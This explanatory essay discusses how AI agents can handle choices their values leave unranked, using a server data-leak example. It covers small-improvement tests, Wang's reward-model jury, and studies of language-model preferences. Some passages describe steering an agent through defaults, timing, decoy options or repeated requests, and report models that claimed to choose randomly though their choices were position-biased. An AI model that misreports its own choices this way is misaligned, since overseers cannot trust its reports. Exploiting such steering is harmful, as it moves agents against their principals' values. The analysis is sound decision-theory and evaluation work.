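# How an AI agent should act when its values leave options incomparable

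## Choices that an agent's values do not rank

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal, and it usually has several values to serve at once. A driving system has to be safe and also make progress, and a system that allocates donated organs has to save lives and also give every region a fair share. Such an agent can have to choose between two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. Philosophers have worked on such choices since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in human careers and loyalties. They call the options incommensurable, incomparable or on a par, but disagree about what these words mean. In *Hard Choices*, for example, Ruth Chang (2017) uses "incommensurable" for options that merely lack a common unit of measurement, so one of them may still be plainly better. This section calls the options "unranked"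 because that word is neutral between the theories.

Suppose an agent that looks after a company's servers finds that a live service is leaking customers' personal data. The agent can patch the service while it keeps running (A), shut it down (B), do nothing (C) or switch it to a restricted mode (D). Each option has a score on the two values that bear on the choice, continuity of service and privacy. Doing nothing scores low even on continuity, because the leak will probably force a longer outage later.

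The agent combines the scores in a weighted sum, with weight w on service and 1 − w on privacy. Its instructions allow any w from 0.4 to 0.6, and the values in this range are the admissible weights.

| Option | Service | Privacy | Total at w = 0.4 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patch while running | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| B: shut down | 5 | 7 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
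| D: restricted mode | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| C: do nothing | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The total for A is 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w, and for B it is 5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 2w. The totals are equal at w = 0.5, with shutting down (B) scoring higher below that point and patching (A) scoring higher above it. Nothing in the agent's values favours one half of the range over the other, so neither option is better. The ranking of restricted mode also reverses against A at w = 0.475 and against B at w = 0.55. Only doing nothing is ruled out, because every alternative scores higher under every admissible weight.

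### The small-improvement test

It is tempting to call A and B a tie. To check, suppose the agent finds a slightly better patch, A+, with scores of 8.2 and 4.2. Its total is 4.2 + 4w, which is 0.2 more than A's whatever the weight, so A+ is better than A. Against B it wins only when w is above roughly 0.467. At w = 0.4 it still loses, 5.8 to 6.2. So A+ is not better than B. But if A and B had been equally good, anything better than A would have been better than B too. They were not equally good. (A big enough improvement does settle the matter: add more than 0.6 to both of A's scores and it beats B across the whole range.)

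This is the small-improvement test. Chang, who named the argument behind it, traces the first full version she knows of to Ronald de Sousa in 1974. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known example, a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Making the legal career slightly better does not make it the better choice, as it would if the two were equally good. Chang adds that the improvement must be in something that matters to the choice, a condition some versions of the argument neglect. Adding a gift voucher for the engineers to the patch, for example, would not show how the options compare on service and privacy, because the voucher improves neither.

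In the classic human case, a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in occupied France had to choose between leaving for Britain to join the Free French Forces and staying with his mother, who badly needed him. Neither option seemed better. If the crossing were a little safer, leaving would be a better option than it was, but it still would not seem better than staying. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, adds that the choice would be just as hard if the student knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer.

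### Why one number per option is not enough

Standard decision theory assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or the two are equally good. This assumption fails in the leak case, so a single utility function cannot fully represent the agent's values.

A utility function assigns each option a number so that one option is better than another exactly when its number is higher. Suppose some function u did this for the leak. Neither A nor B is better, so u(A) = u(B). A+ is better than A, so u(A+) exceeds u(A) and therefore u(B). That would make A+ better than B, which it is not, so no utility function can represent these options. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* notes that the same argument applies even if the numbers represent only positions in an order, not amounts of value. Two numbers per option are enough here, namely its totals at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6,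 the ends of the range. Because the totals are linear in w, one option beats another under every admissible weight exactly when its total is higher at both ends.

Engineers usually get the single number back by fixing the weight. Wang describes a self-driving car's planning module, which picks the trajectory that minimises one cost function, a weighted sum of terms such as safety, comfort and progress. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the results reflect a defensible view of how to share out risk on the road. In the leak, the answer is to shut down if w is fixed at 0.49 and to patch if it is fixed at 0.51. At exactly 0.5 the two options tie, and the trivial improvement from A to A+ would break the tie.

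Sometimes the people building the system see this and leave the final choice to someone else. Wang's other example is a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. Once its parameters are set, each policy ranks every candidate for every organ. But the policies differ in total deaths, fairness between regions and transport distance. The researchers discarded any policy that did worse than another on some measure and better on none, and left policymakers to choose among the rest, so the unranked choice was between policies rather than between patients.

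### What might lie behind the pattern

Several quite different accounts of value are compatible with the arithmetic. On the ordinary view, any option is better than, worse than or as good as any other. The accounts are easiest to follow in order of how much of that view they give up.

On the epistemic view nothing is given up, because a complete ranking exists and we just do not know it. The true weight might be 0.47, and the range from 0.4 to 0.6 measures our ignorance. The most ambitious argument for a complete ranking comes from language. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020), in *The Case for Comparability*, hold that every comparative expression obeys one principle: if two things both have some degree of a quality, such as weight or goodness, one of them must have at least as much of it as the other. They argue that without this principle nobody can explain why several plainly valid patterns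 of inference are valid. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) answer one group of their arguments, which depends on the premise that anything good is better than anything not good. Chang argues against hidden facts with cases where the chooser is the authority. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier, then tries the pie with whipped cream, which improves the pie but still does not make it tastier than the sorbet. It is hard to see what this person is ignorant of. That reply is convincing for desserts but less so for software, whose weights come from a principal who may hold a firm view that nobody has asked about. Whether a true weight exists matters in practice. If it does, and the agent thinks every value in the range equally likely, the agent should use the average, 0.5, which ranks A+ above B after all.

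Espinoza objected in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the small-improvement test cannot distinguish options that do not compare from options whose comparison is vague, or indeterminate. John Broome bases his account on the second possibility in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022). "Bald" is a vague word because some people are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, even when we know how many hairs they have. Broome treats a vague word as a bundle of sharp meanings, and a claim is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. If each admissible weight is one sharp meaning of "better", then it is definitely true that A is better, B is better, or they tie, because one of the three holds at each weight. But no single one of them is definitely true.

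Broome's best argument is that "better" is vague whatever else is the case, so this explanation needs no extra assumption. It also accounts for gradation. In a series of versions of the student's choice, running from a nearly hopeless crossing to an easy one, leaving should come steadily closer to being better than staying. On the vagueness view it does, because leaving is better on more and more of the sharp meanings of "better". If there were instead a zone in which leaving is definitely not better, definitely not worse and definitely not equal, every version inside the zone would apparently have the same standing. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive, and he has already had to give up a "collapsing principle" he once relied on. It said roughly that if Y is definitely not better than X, while it is not definite that X is no better than Y, then X is definitely better. Luke Elson gave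 a counterexample based on his taste in holidays. He prefers large countries to countries that are not large and has no other preference about size. France is borderline large. The principle implies that France is definitely large when it is compared with Ireland, but definitely not large when it is compared with China.

Chang's objection to the vagueness view is different and, in the student's case, more troubling. If it is simply indeterminate how the options compare, the student can rationally settle the matter any way he likes, and that does not seem true of a choice between his mother and the war.

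Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, keep a range of orderings but read it as a range of preferences that an agent may reasonably have. One option is better than another when every permissible ordering puts it higher, and two options are equally good when every permissible ordering puts them level. If the orderings disagree about a pair, the pair is unranked. This fits the leak almost exactly, since each admissible weight produces one permissible ordering, and Hájek and Rabinowicz also attribute the disagreement to the lack of a fixed exchange rate between the criteria. The best argument for their account is that it captures how some comparisons feel harder than others. Asked whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, most people can't say. It is a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier again over Schumann, and obvious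 over Salieri. So Hájek and Rabinowicz count orderings, and call an option "almost better" if nearly all of them favour it. If every weight in the range counts the same, A is ahead of B on half of it and A+ on two thirds. A patch scoring 8.5 and 4.5 would be ahead on eleven twelfths, which is probably enough to call it "almost better".

Strict incomparability is the bleaker view that no comparative relation holds between the two options. Raz held this view, and his strongest example is an offer of a large sum of money to leave one's spouse for a month. He argues that people resent such an offer because they believe companionship and money cannot be traded off against each other, and that holding this belief is part of being capable of the relationship. He does not conclude that companionship is worth more, since then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. In their 2025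 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh report Chang's objection that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. Chang also has the more general worry that if no comparative relation holds between the options, reason cannot guide the choice, and whoever picks one is no longer choosing as a rational agent. Raz can answer that a choice is justified as long as no alternative is better, which is also the economist Amartya Sen's standard. Whether or not this answer succeeds, strict incomparability is hard to believe in the case of the leak, because the company already accepts some exchanges of service for privacy and refuses others.

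Chang agrees that A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good, but she argues that the two can still be compared through a fourth relation, which she calls parity. When one thing is better than another, the difference between them has a size and a direction, and when they are equally good, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference has a size but no direction. For example, sorbet and pie are both delicious in very different ways, and the difference between them favours neither.

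Chang's main argument for comparability uses a series of small changes. Michelangelo and Mozart seem impossible to rank for creativity, but a hopeless sculptor is certainly less creative than Mozart, and enough small improvements would turn that sculptor into Michelangelo. Chang thinks a small change in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so she concludes that Michelangelo and Mozart are comparable. The same argument applies to the leak. A poor patch scoring 6.9 on service and 4 on privacy is worse than B under every admissible weight, and eleven improvements of 0.1 on service would turn it into A. But arguments of this form also prove that one grain of sand is a heap. In the leak example, the patch stops being worse than B under every admissible weight just as its service score reaches 7, however small the steps.

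Parity is also awkward for machines to handle. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022) point out in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that parity is not transitive, since A can be on a par with B, and B with A+, even though A+ is better than A. A system that learned to recognise parity would need training data about pairs of items, because scoring each item separately would not capture the relation.

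All these accounts except the epistemic view agree that a small improvement does not settle the choice, which is what the agent most needs to know. They differ over what a sensible agent may do next. Gaps in a ranking can also arise from combining criteria, without any theory of value. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of voters' rankings into one complete and transitive ranking while meeting three modest conditions: the result follows the voters when they are unanimous about a pair, the ranking of any pair depends only on how the voters rank that pair, and no single voter dictates the result. Criteria can take the place of voters. If one criterion ranks X above Y above Z, another Y above Z above X, and a third Z above X above Y, a majority of criteria favours X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which forms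 a cycle. An agent can avoid this by giving up completeness and ranking one option above another only when all the criteria agree. That rule meets every other condition but leaves a gap wherever the criteria conflict. Hájek and Rabinowicz's definition of "better" is a rule of this kind, applied to permissible orderings. Limiting the weights on the criteria closes some of the gaps. For example, the poor patch is better than B on service but worse on privacy, so the criteria alone do not rank the two, but B comes out ahead at every weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

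### Five strategies and three yardsticks

With doing nothing ruled out, the agent still has to choose among A, B and D. It can hand the choice to a human, for instance by waking the engineer on call. It can choose at random. It can keep the current state unless another option is better under every admissible weight. Under that rule the agent must still act tonight, because all three remaining options beat doing nothing, but an agent already in restricted mode would stay there. The agent can also prefer an action it can undo, because a stopped service can be restarted but a leak can't be reversed. Or it can commit to one option and its reason, which for software means at least recording a priority and keeping to it, such as privacy before uptime whenever personal data is leaking.

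Three criteria help to compare these strategies. The first is predictability, which is how well the principal and third parties can foresee what the agent will do, both in a single case and over many. An agent that decides by flipping a fair coin is unpredictable in any single case, but over a thousand cases it will choose each option about half the time.

Manipulability is how far someone can steer an agent's choice by arranging offers, defaults, descriptions or timing, without changing what is at stake. An agent is especially easy to manipulate when its values don't rank the options. Someone who wants the service kept running would struggle to argue the agent out of an option that is clearly best, but if its values permit either option, they may only need to present patching as the default or send the request a minute before a deadline.

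Responsibility concerns who answers for the outcome. If the agent patches the service and more records leak in the meantime, nobody can defend patching as the best option, because it was not. Customers will question whoever made the choice or decided how the agent would make it: the engineer who approved the patch, the manager who left the weight unspecified, or the developer who wrote the rule for breaking deadlocks.

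## How to tell an unranked pair from a tie or a gap in knowledge

If an agent cannot rank two options because it lacks information, it should find out more. If the options are equally good, it can pick either without loss. It needs a further strategy, such as asking a human or keeping the status quo, only if the pair is unranked.

In the leak example, an unranked pair, a tie and a gap in knowledge can look alike. The table gives patching (A) a privacy score of 4. The agent may have chosen that score because it has read the logs and knows exactly what will leak while the patch goes in. But it could also reach a 4 without knowing which data are leaking. Suppose patching deserves a 7 if the data are only e-mail addresses and a 1 if they are passport numbers. If both are equally likely, the average is 4. With a 7, patching beats shutting down (B) at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and with a 1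 it loses at every weight in that range, so checking the logs would settle the choice. A tie would be something like a choice between two consoles from which the agent can run the same shutdown.

If the agent mistakes an unranked pair for a gap in knowledge, it keeps reading logs while the data leaks. If it mistakes the pair for a tie, it will let any trivial advantage decide. And if it mistakes a gap in knowledge for an unranked pair, it may wake an engineer at three in the morning over a question it could have answered by reading a log file.

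### Why standard optimisers miss the difference

Wang argues that every agent designed as an optimiser fails to recognise unranked pairs, which he calls the Identification Problem. Whether an agent could resolve such a choice by changing its own priorities is a separate problem. He considers the tools an engineer would use to identify unranked pairs.

A weighted sum gives each option one number, so it can only report a winner or a tie.

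Pareto optimisation, which the liver researchers used to discard policies, keeps the values separate but leaves too many options. The poor patch from the earlier example survives a Pareto comparison with B, although B is better at every admissible weight. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both Pareto optimal, but nobody finds the choice hard. The method also can't distinguish a tie from an unranked pair. A bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a bundle of 1 apple and 7 oranges are both Pareto optimal, whether a shopper is indifferent between them or finds them unranked.

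Policy entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its probability over the available actions, also can't distinguish these cases. With two options it is highest at 50/50, and an agent can arrive at 50/50 because the options tie, because it has not read the logs, or because its values don't rank them. Perplexity, a related measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next word, has the same defect. Low entropy doesn't show that a ranking exists either, since an agent may choose patching every time only because its engineers fixed w at 0.51.

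The argument works against these tools as engineers normally use them. It does not show that software cannot recognise an unranked pair, since an engineer can store a range of weights as easily as a single one, and Wang's own remedy does roughly that.

He expects the problem to cause three kinds of trouble. One, which he calls blockage, arises because most moral outlooks give no exact exchange rate between values such as efficiency and fairness. If ethics experts agreed completely about the values and agreed that a certain choice was hard, an agent that found a clear winner would not match their judgment. Pure utilitarianism and theories that put principles in a strict order of priority avoid this, but few people want to build agents on those alone.

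Untrustworthiness is about how people regard the agent. If Sartre's student had found his choice easy, we would suspect that something was wrong with him, and Wang thinks we would similarly hesitate to trust software that never finds a choice hard. This is the weakest of the three, because a system could earn that trust just by printing a few sentences saying the decision was difficult.

An agent trained on records of people's choices can learn a preference that nobody had. Suppose someone chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. They may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or started without a preference and formed one by thinking it over. The record of the choice is the same in each case.

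Wang concedes that older software could not recognise hard choices either and that nobody complained, but he replies that AI agents do more general work under less supervision. He also accepts that some agents are better off without this ability, such as a self-driving car, which would be dangerous if it stopped to report every hard choice.

### A jury of reward models

The remedy starts from Hájek and Rabinowicz's idea that an unranked pair is one on which permissible orderings disagree. They compare the orderings to the members of a jury, and Wang turns the jury into a procedure:

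1. Build several reward models, which are functions that score options, and give each one a different admissible weight.
2. Have every model score both options.
3. If all of them score the same option higher, that option is better.
4. If all of them score the two options equally, the options tie.
5. Otherwise the pair is unranked.

Most ensemble methods in machine learning take a vote or an average. This one requires unanimity, because its purpose is to detect disagreement. With three models, at w = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, it gives these results for the leak:

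| Pair | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B, 6.2 to 5.6 | equal, 6.0 | A, 6.4 to 5.8 | unranked |
| A+ and B | B, 6.2 to 5.8 | A+, 6.2 to 6.0 | A+, 6.6 to 5.8 | unranked |
| A+ and A | A+, 5.8 to 5.6 | A+, 6.2 to 6.0 | A+, 6.6 to 6.4 | A+ is better |
| B and C | B, 6.2 to 4.0 | B, 6.0 to 4.0 | B, 5.8 to 4.0 | B is better |
| B from either console | equal, 6.2 | equal, 6.0 | equal, 5.8 | tie |

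The procedure passes the small-improvement test, since replacing A with A+ leaves the pair unranked. When totals are linear in w, two options with equal totals at two different weights must have identical scores on both values. The procedure therefore reports ties only between such options, and never between a patch and a shutdown. A programmer also has to decide how to treat near-unanimity, where one option wins at most weights but not all. For example, a patch scoring 8.6 and 4.6 equals B at w = 0.4 and beats it at the other two weights. It is not better than B by the definition used so far, though many people would happily choose it.

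When the agent is missing facts, it should run the procedure once for each way the facts might be, rather than once with an average score. For a leak it has not investigated, entering the average privacy score of 4 would make the three models disagree, and the procedure would wrongly return "unranked". If the models agree within each case but the winner changes from one case to the next, the agent should find out which case is true. If they still disagree when the facts are fixed, more facts of that kind won't help.

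It is harder to tell an unranked pair from ignorance about the weight itself. Wang distinguishes his proposal from robust optimisation, which is used when the correct weights exist but are unknown. He assumes that no single correct weight exists. But three models with weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 produce the same output on either assumption. The two cases differ in how the range was chosen. The company may have decided to permit all of it, or an engineer may have guessed at a figure that the company could have supplied.

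The result therefore depends on the range of weights, which can be too wide or too narrow. If the engineers admit every weight from 0 to 1, the procedure becomes little more than a Pareto comparison. A patch scoring 10 on service and 6.9 on privacy would still be unranked against a shutdown scoring 5 and 7, because the shutdown scores higher when all the weight is on privacy. The procedure would then label nearly every choice "hard", and the label would stop being useful.

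If the engineers allow only weights from 0.51 to 0.6, every model ranks A above B. The scores are 6.04 and 5.98 at 0.51, and the gap is wider at higher weights. The agent then reports that patching is better, which the company's values do not support. In practice, this error is more worrying than too many alarms, because engineers notice excess alarms but can easily overlook a false ranking, which looks just like a true one.

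Wang proposes the ensemble but did not build it. He expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

### Whether language models have complete preferences

Many agents now run on large language models, which have no explicit list of the weights given to each value that engineers can inspect. Wang doubts that such a model weighs anything when it recommends Lisbon, since it is predicting what a decision-maker would write. But if the model's output determines what an agent does, the pattern of its choices matters whether or not it weighs anything.

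The best-known measurements come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which state in a pair they would prefer. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and fitted a utility to each outcome with some random variation around it. Larger models chose more decisively, and in the largest ones the probability of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1%. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the exercise with seven newer models and four subjects, including countries and policies. Its fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting.

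These figures provide a good deal of evidence about whether the models' preferences are consistent, but very little about whether they are complete. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, but they told the models to respond with only "A" or "B", so a model could not report that neither option was better. If a model always names the first option when it can't rank a pair, it will choose each outcome 50% of the time once the order is swapped, and the fitted utilities will treat the unranked pair as a tie.

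Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for patterns in models' preferences that a single utility function would miss. They asked seven open-weight models to choose between every pair of items in sets of 50. One set came from the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two groups of people. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Such inconsistencies were too frequent for one ordering plus independent noise to explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same.

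They then fitted a mixture, in which the model draws one of several consistent orderings each time it answers. It often predicted unseen choices better than a single ordering did. On the Moral Machine the effective number of orderings, which counts them by how much weight they carry, ran from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. For human respondents it was 2.57. (The fit allowed at most five orderings and was less accurate near that limit, so the highest figure is rough.)

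This looks very much like a jury, but there are two reasons not to read it as evidence of unranked values. First, Chawla and colleagues also found mixtures on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver forty-first among 50 American cities by population in its main ordering and third in some others. Denver has a definite population, so the difference reflects confusion about a fact. Second, a mixture answers with whichever ordering it draws, without comparing the orderings, so a user who asks once gets a confident answer and no sign that the next user may get the opposite one.

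### What happens when a neutral answer is available

The obvious improvement is to let the model decline to choose, which can change its answers substantially. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compares two scales for rating the value of human lives in different countries. GPT-4o valued lives equally across nationalities on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but ranked countries on a four-point scale without one.

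*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a test of 24 models with two extra answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time. "Equal Preference" means a tie, while "Depends" might mean a missing fact or a conflict of values. Neither answer means "neither option is better, and they aren't equal either". The study still counts both as neutral and leaves them out of its rankings.

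A neutral answer may also be a way of avoiding the question. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) added "Prefer not to answer" to social bias tests where the facts given do not settle the question. Across ten models, it accounted for at least 80% of answers on one benchmark and for less than 20% on another. In one test the models had to say whether a man or a woman was more likely to have written a toxic sentence. OSS-120B declined 48% of the time. Among its remaining answers, "man" led "woman" by 99.8 percentage points, up from 84.8 without the neutral option. On other tests the option made the remaining answers less skewed.

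Some models said they were choosing at random. Marcuzzi and colleagues checked this by swapping the positions of the two candidates. A random chooser would pick the same person after the swap about half the time, but most models did so far more often, in one case every time. It is therefore worth checking a model's choices even when it says it is undecided.

In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) ran the closest test of the skill an agent needs in the leak case. They gave four models, all since superseded, a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. In the difficult cases, neither bundle could match the other item for item, so the correct answer was that the ranking did not settle the question. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OSS-120B almost always chose the bundle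 containing the single best item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held 20. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption. The same mistake in the leak case would be to read "privacy matters most" into instructions that say only that privacy matters.

GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B also made the opposite error. Given a list of pairwise preferences, they often declared two items incomparable when a longer search would have found a chain of preferences connecting them. Adding the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini spot the open cases, but led Claude to choose it in cases that had an answer. So whether the same model ranks too quickly or gives up too quickly can depend on the format. These tests only cover what a person's stated preferences imply, and the person may well have a firm view about the bundles that they didn't mention.

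### Whether choices alone can reveal an unranked pair

Wang claims that behaviour alone cannot clearly separate an unranked pair from a tie or from uncertainty. This is right for a single choice, but repeated small-improvement tests can distinguish these cases better.

Suppose the agent in the leak has to answer every time, so it draws one of its three weights at random and tosses a coin if the totals are equal. It will choose A+ over A every time and A over B half the time. It will choose A+ over B two thirds of the time, because A+ wins at two of the three weights.

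If an agent instead values A and B equally, and its answers vary only through independent noise of the same kind on every option, its choices obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If it picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, then it picks X over Z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. It picks A+ over A every time and A over B half the time, so it must pick A+ over B every time. A rate of two thirds breaks the rule, so behaviour can be evidence against a tie. Chawla and colleagues used the same rule to show that a single noisy ordering could not explain their data.

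Uncertainty is harder to rule out. The agent that has not read the logs guesses afresh each time whether e-mail addresses or passport numbers are leaking. It also picks A+ over A every time, because the improvement helps in both cases, and picks A+ over B only half the time. Each guess affects A and A+ together, and Chawla and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish such correlated noise from multiple orderings. An experimenter can tell the agent what is leaking and repeat the test. If its choices become consistent, it had been missing a fact. If they don't, either its weights conflict or it has one true weight and is unsure what it is. No series of choices can distinguish these two possibilities, so Wang is right to that extent.

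In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran the largest experiment of this kind so far. They took statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, making ladders of seven steps. They used another model to check that each step was an improvement, which left 100 of the 146 ladders, and then compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A ladder passed against a given statement if its win rate never fell from one step to the next.

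Letting a model reason before answering helped more than making it larger. Reasoning raised the pass rate from 41.3% to 58.6% for GPT-5.4, from 54.1% to 74.3% for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and from 25.3% to 58.2% for Nano, the smallest version.

These failures do not show that the preferences are incomplete. An agent with a range of weights may stay undecided through several improvements to an option, but an improvement should never make the option less likely to win. A real fall in its win rate points to instability. However, an undecided model can also fail by chance. If its true rate of choosing the option is 50% at several steps in a row and its answers vary between trials, chance alone will produce small dips, and Ajayi and colleagues count any dip as a failure. With an unranked pair, the rate would barely change over several real improvements and then rise. Their main measure does not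 distinguish this plateau from a sudden jump, since both pass.

### What forced comparisons lose when people are undecided

Developers often train AI systems on human answers to questions of the form "which of these two is better?", usually without an option to abstain. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person with several priorities, each of which completely ranks the possible decision rules. The person can be undecided in two ways. If a runaway trolley will hit either their mother or a thousand strangers, strong priorities favor opposite options, which the paper calls conflict. If it will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, no priority strongly favors either option, which is indifference. When the person has to pick one, their answer is recorded as a preference in both cases.

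The leak example shows how this can mislead a system that learns from the answers. Suppose two engineers both accept any weight from 0.4 to 0.6. When undecided, the first always says "shut down" and the second always says "patch". Adding d to both of the patch's scores makes the two options equal at w = 0.5 − d/6. The first engineer still says "shut down" when d is 0.5 but switches to "patch" when d is 0.7. A learner that assumes each engineer has one exact weight would infer that the first engineer's is between 0.383 and 0.417. If the shutdown is improved instead, the same arithmetic puts the second engineer's weight between 0.583 and 0.617. The learner therefore treats the engineers as disagreeing, although they accept the same range of weights and differ only in what they say when undecided.

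If the engineers can answer "undecided", the same questions can be used to measure the range. If they are undecided at 0.5 and decided at 0.7, the lower end of the range is between 0.383 and 0.417. Improving the shutdown locates the upper end. The builder of an ensemble can also use the measured range to choose the weights instead of guessing.

Flanigan and Si tested the general idea in simulations where each priority concerned one known feature of the options. When simulated people resolved their indecision differently from how the learning method assumed, accuracy fell badly on some measures and modestly on others. Allowing reports of indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even when one answer covered both conflict and indifference. This partly answers Wang's objection that ordinary respondents cannot be expected to tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty,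 and that relying on the few experts who can would be undemocratic. Respondents may not need the concept if their reactions to a series of small improvements in an option can be used to distinguish these cases. They do need to know the relevant facts, because otherwise "undecided" may only mean that they lack information.

Some priorities never show up in single comparisons, even when people can answer "undecided". For example, an engineer may want the agent to spread outages fairly, so that the same customers do not lose service every time. Whether to shut down tonight then depends on what the agent does on other nights, which a question about tonight alone leaves out. Flanigan and Si show that the strongest priorities of this kind cannot be detected in data from single comparisons, and they propose asking people to state their priorities directly.

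## Ruling options out, in one choice and over a series

An agent whose values don't rank two options can still shorten its list. In the leak example, doing nothing (C) has already been ruled out, which leaves patching (A), shutting down (B) and restricted mode (D). Decision theorists have two tests for deciding which options to keep, and they give different results for restricted mode.

### Two tests for a single choice

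An option is undominated, or maximal, if no single alternative beats it under every admissible weight (0.4 to 0.6 in the leak case). A, B and D are all undominated, because each beats each of the other two at some weight in that range.

An option is E-admissible if it is best or tied for best under at least one admissible weight. A is best at weights of 0.5 and above, and B at weights of 0.5 and below. D always scores 5.9, while the better of A and B never scores below 6.0, so D is never best.

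| Option | Undominated | E-admissible | Worst total in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: patch while running | yes | yes | 5.6 |
| B: shut down | yes | yes | 5.8 |
| D: restricted mode | yes | no | 5.9 |
| C: do nothing | no | no | 4.0 |

The case against D is stronger if the agent can draw lots. Suppose it patches with probability one third and shuts down with probability two thirds. It then averages 6 on service and 6 on privacy, so its weighted score is 6.0 at every weight, compared with 5.9 for D. Evren (2012) proves in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that, for a class of incomplete preferences, the two tests agree whenever all such lotteries are available. He also discusses a stricter standard of rational choice that rules out an option like D even when only the three sure options are available.

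This is a good argument for an agent that handles hundreds of similar leaks, since its results will come close to the average. It is weaker for a single night, because after the draw the company has either a patched service or a stopped one, and neither beats restricted mode at every weight.

### Choosing from what is left

A common procedure has two stages. The agent drops the dominated options and then applies a second rule to the rest. A cautious second rule is to pick the option whose worst total is highest, which is D at 5.9. The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose 1986 book *Hard Choices* shares its title with Chang's paper, would compare worst cases only among the E-admissible options. That leaves A and B, and B wins by 5.8 to 5.6. (If the lottery counts as an option, the disagreement disappears. Its worst total is 6.0, and at w = 0.5 it ties with A and B for best, so both rules choose it.)

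The cautious rule suits a principal who will have to answer to people with different priorities. D is never more than 0.5 below the best option at any weight, whereas A and B can each be 0.6 below it. The argument for Levi's rule is that D is not the best option at any weight the company allows. If a customer asked which view of service and privacy had led to restricted mode, the company could not name one.

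But Levi's rule has a serious drawback when other people control the menu. If the agent can choose only between B (shutdown) and D (restricted mode), D is best above 0.55 and B below it, so both are E-admissible, and D wins because its worst case is better (5.9 against 5.8). If someone adds A (the patch), D is no longer best anywhere, so the rule excludes it and B wins. Someone who wants the service stopped could therefore move the agent from restricted mode to a shutdown by proposing a patch that the agent never makes. Human choosers may have a related weakness. Evren mentions a model by Ok, Ortoleva and Riella in which a person undecided between two options leans towards whichever one plainly beats a third.

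Both rules also depend on where each scale's zero point is set. Adding 1 to every option's service score doesn't change how any two options compare at any weight. But the worst totals become 6.0 for A, 6.4 for B and 6.3 for D, so the cautious rule now picks B. Subtracting 2 from the original service scores makes Levi's rule switch from B to A. Whoever sets up the agent should therefore fix the zero points in advance, and people who propose options should not be able to change them.

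### How permitted swaps add up to a loss

Now suppose the agent faces a series of choices. It has scheduled the slightly better patch, A+, when a colleague asks it to shut the service down instead, which is option B. A+ and B are unranked, so the agent's values allow the swap. An hour later another colleague asks it to patch after all, but only the original patch, A, is still available. B and A are also unranked, so the agent may swap again. It has now moved from A+ to A, which scores 0.2 lower under every weight.

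This is a money pump, a series of choices in which the agent's values allow each step, but the agent ends up with something worse than it could have kept. The colleagues need not intend any harm. If the agent decides each swap by tossing a fair coin, it has a one in four chance of making both. If people can repeat a request that it has refused, it will eventually agree, after two requests on average.

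The losses can also grow, because each time the agent comes back from B, the patch it is offered can be another 0.2 worse. If B stays the same, this works four times, for a total loss of 0.8. The next patch is worse than B under every weight, so the agent refuses it. An exploiter can continue by making the shutdown worse as well.

Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. Selection*, proves that systematically randomising between incomparable options can lead to a chain of decisions that loses money. An agent can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one of the options instead. Randomising between equally good options loses no money.

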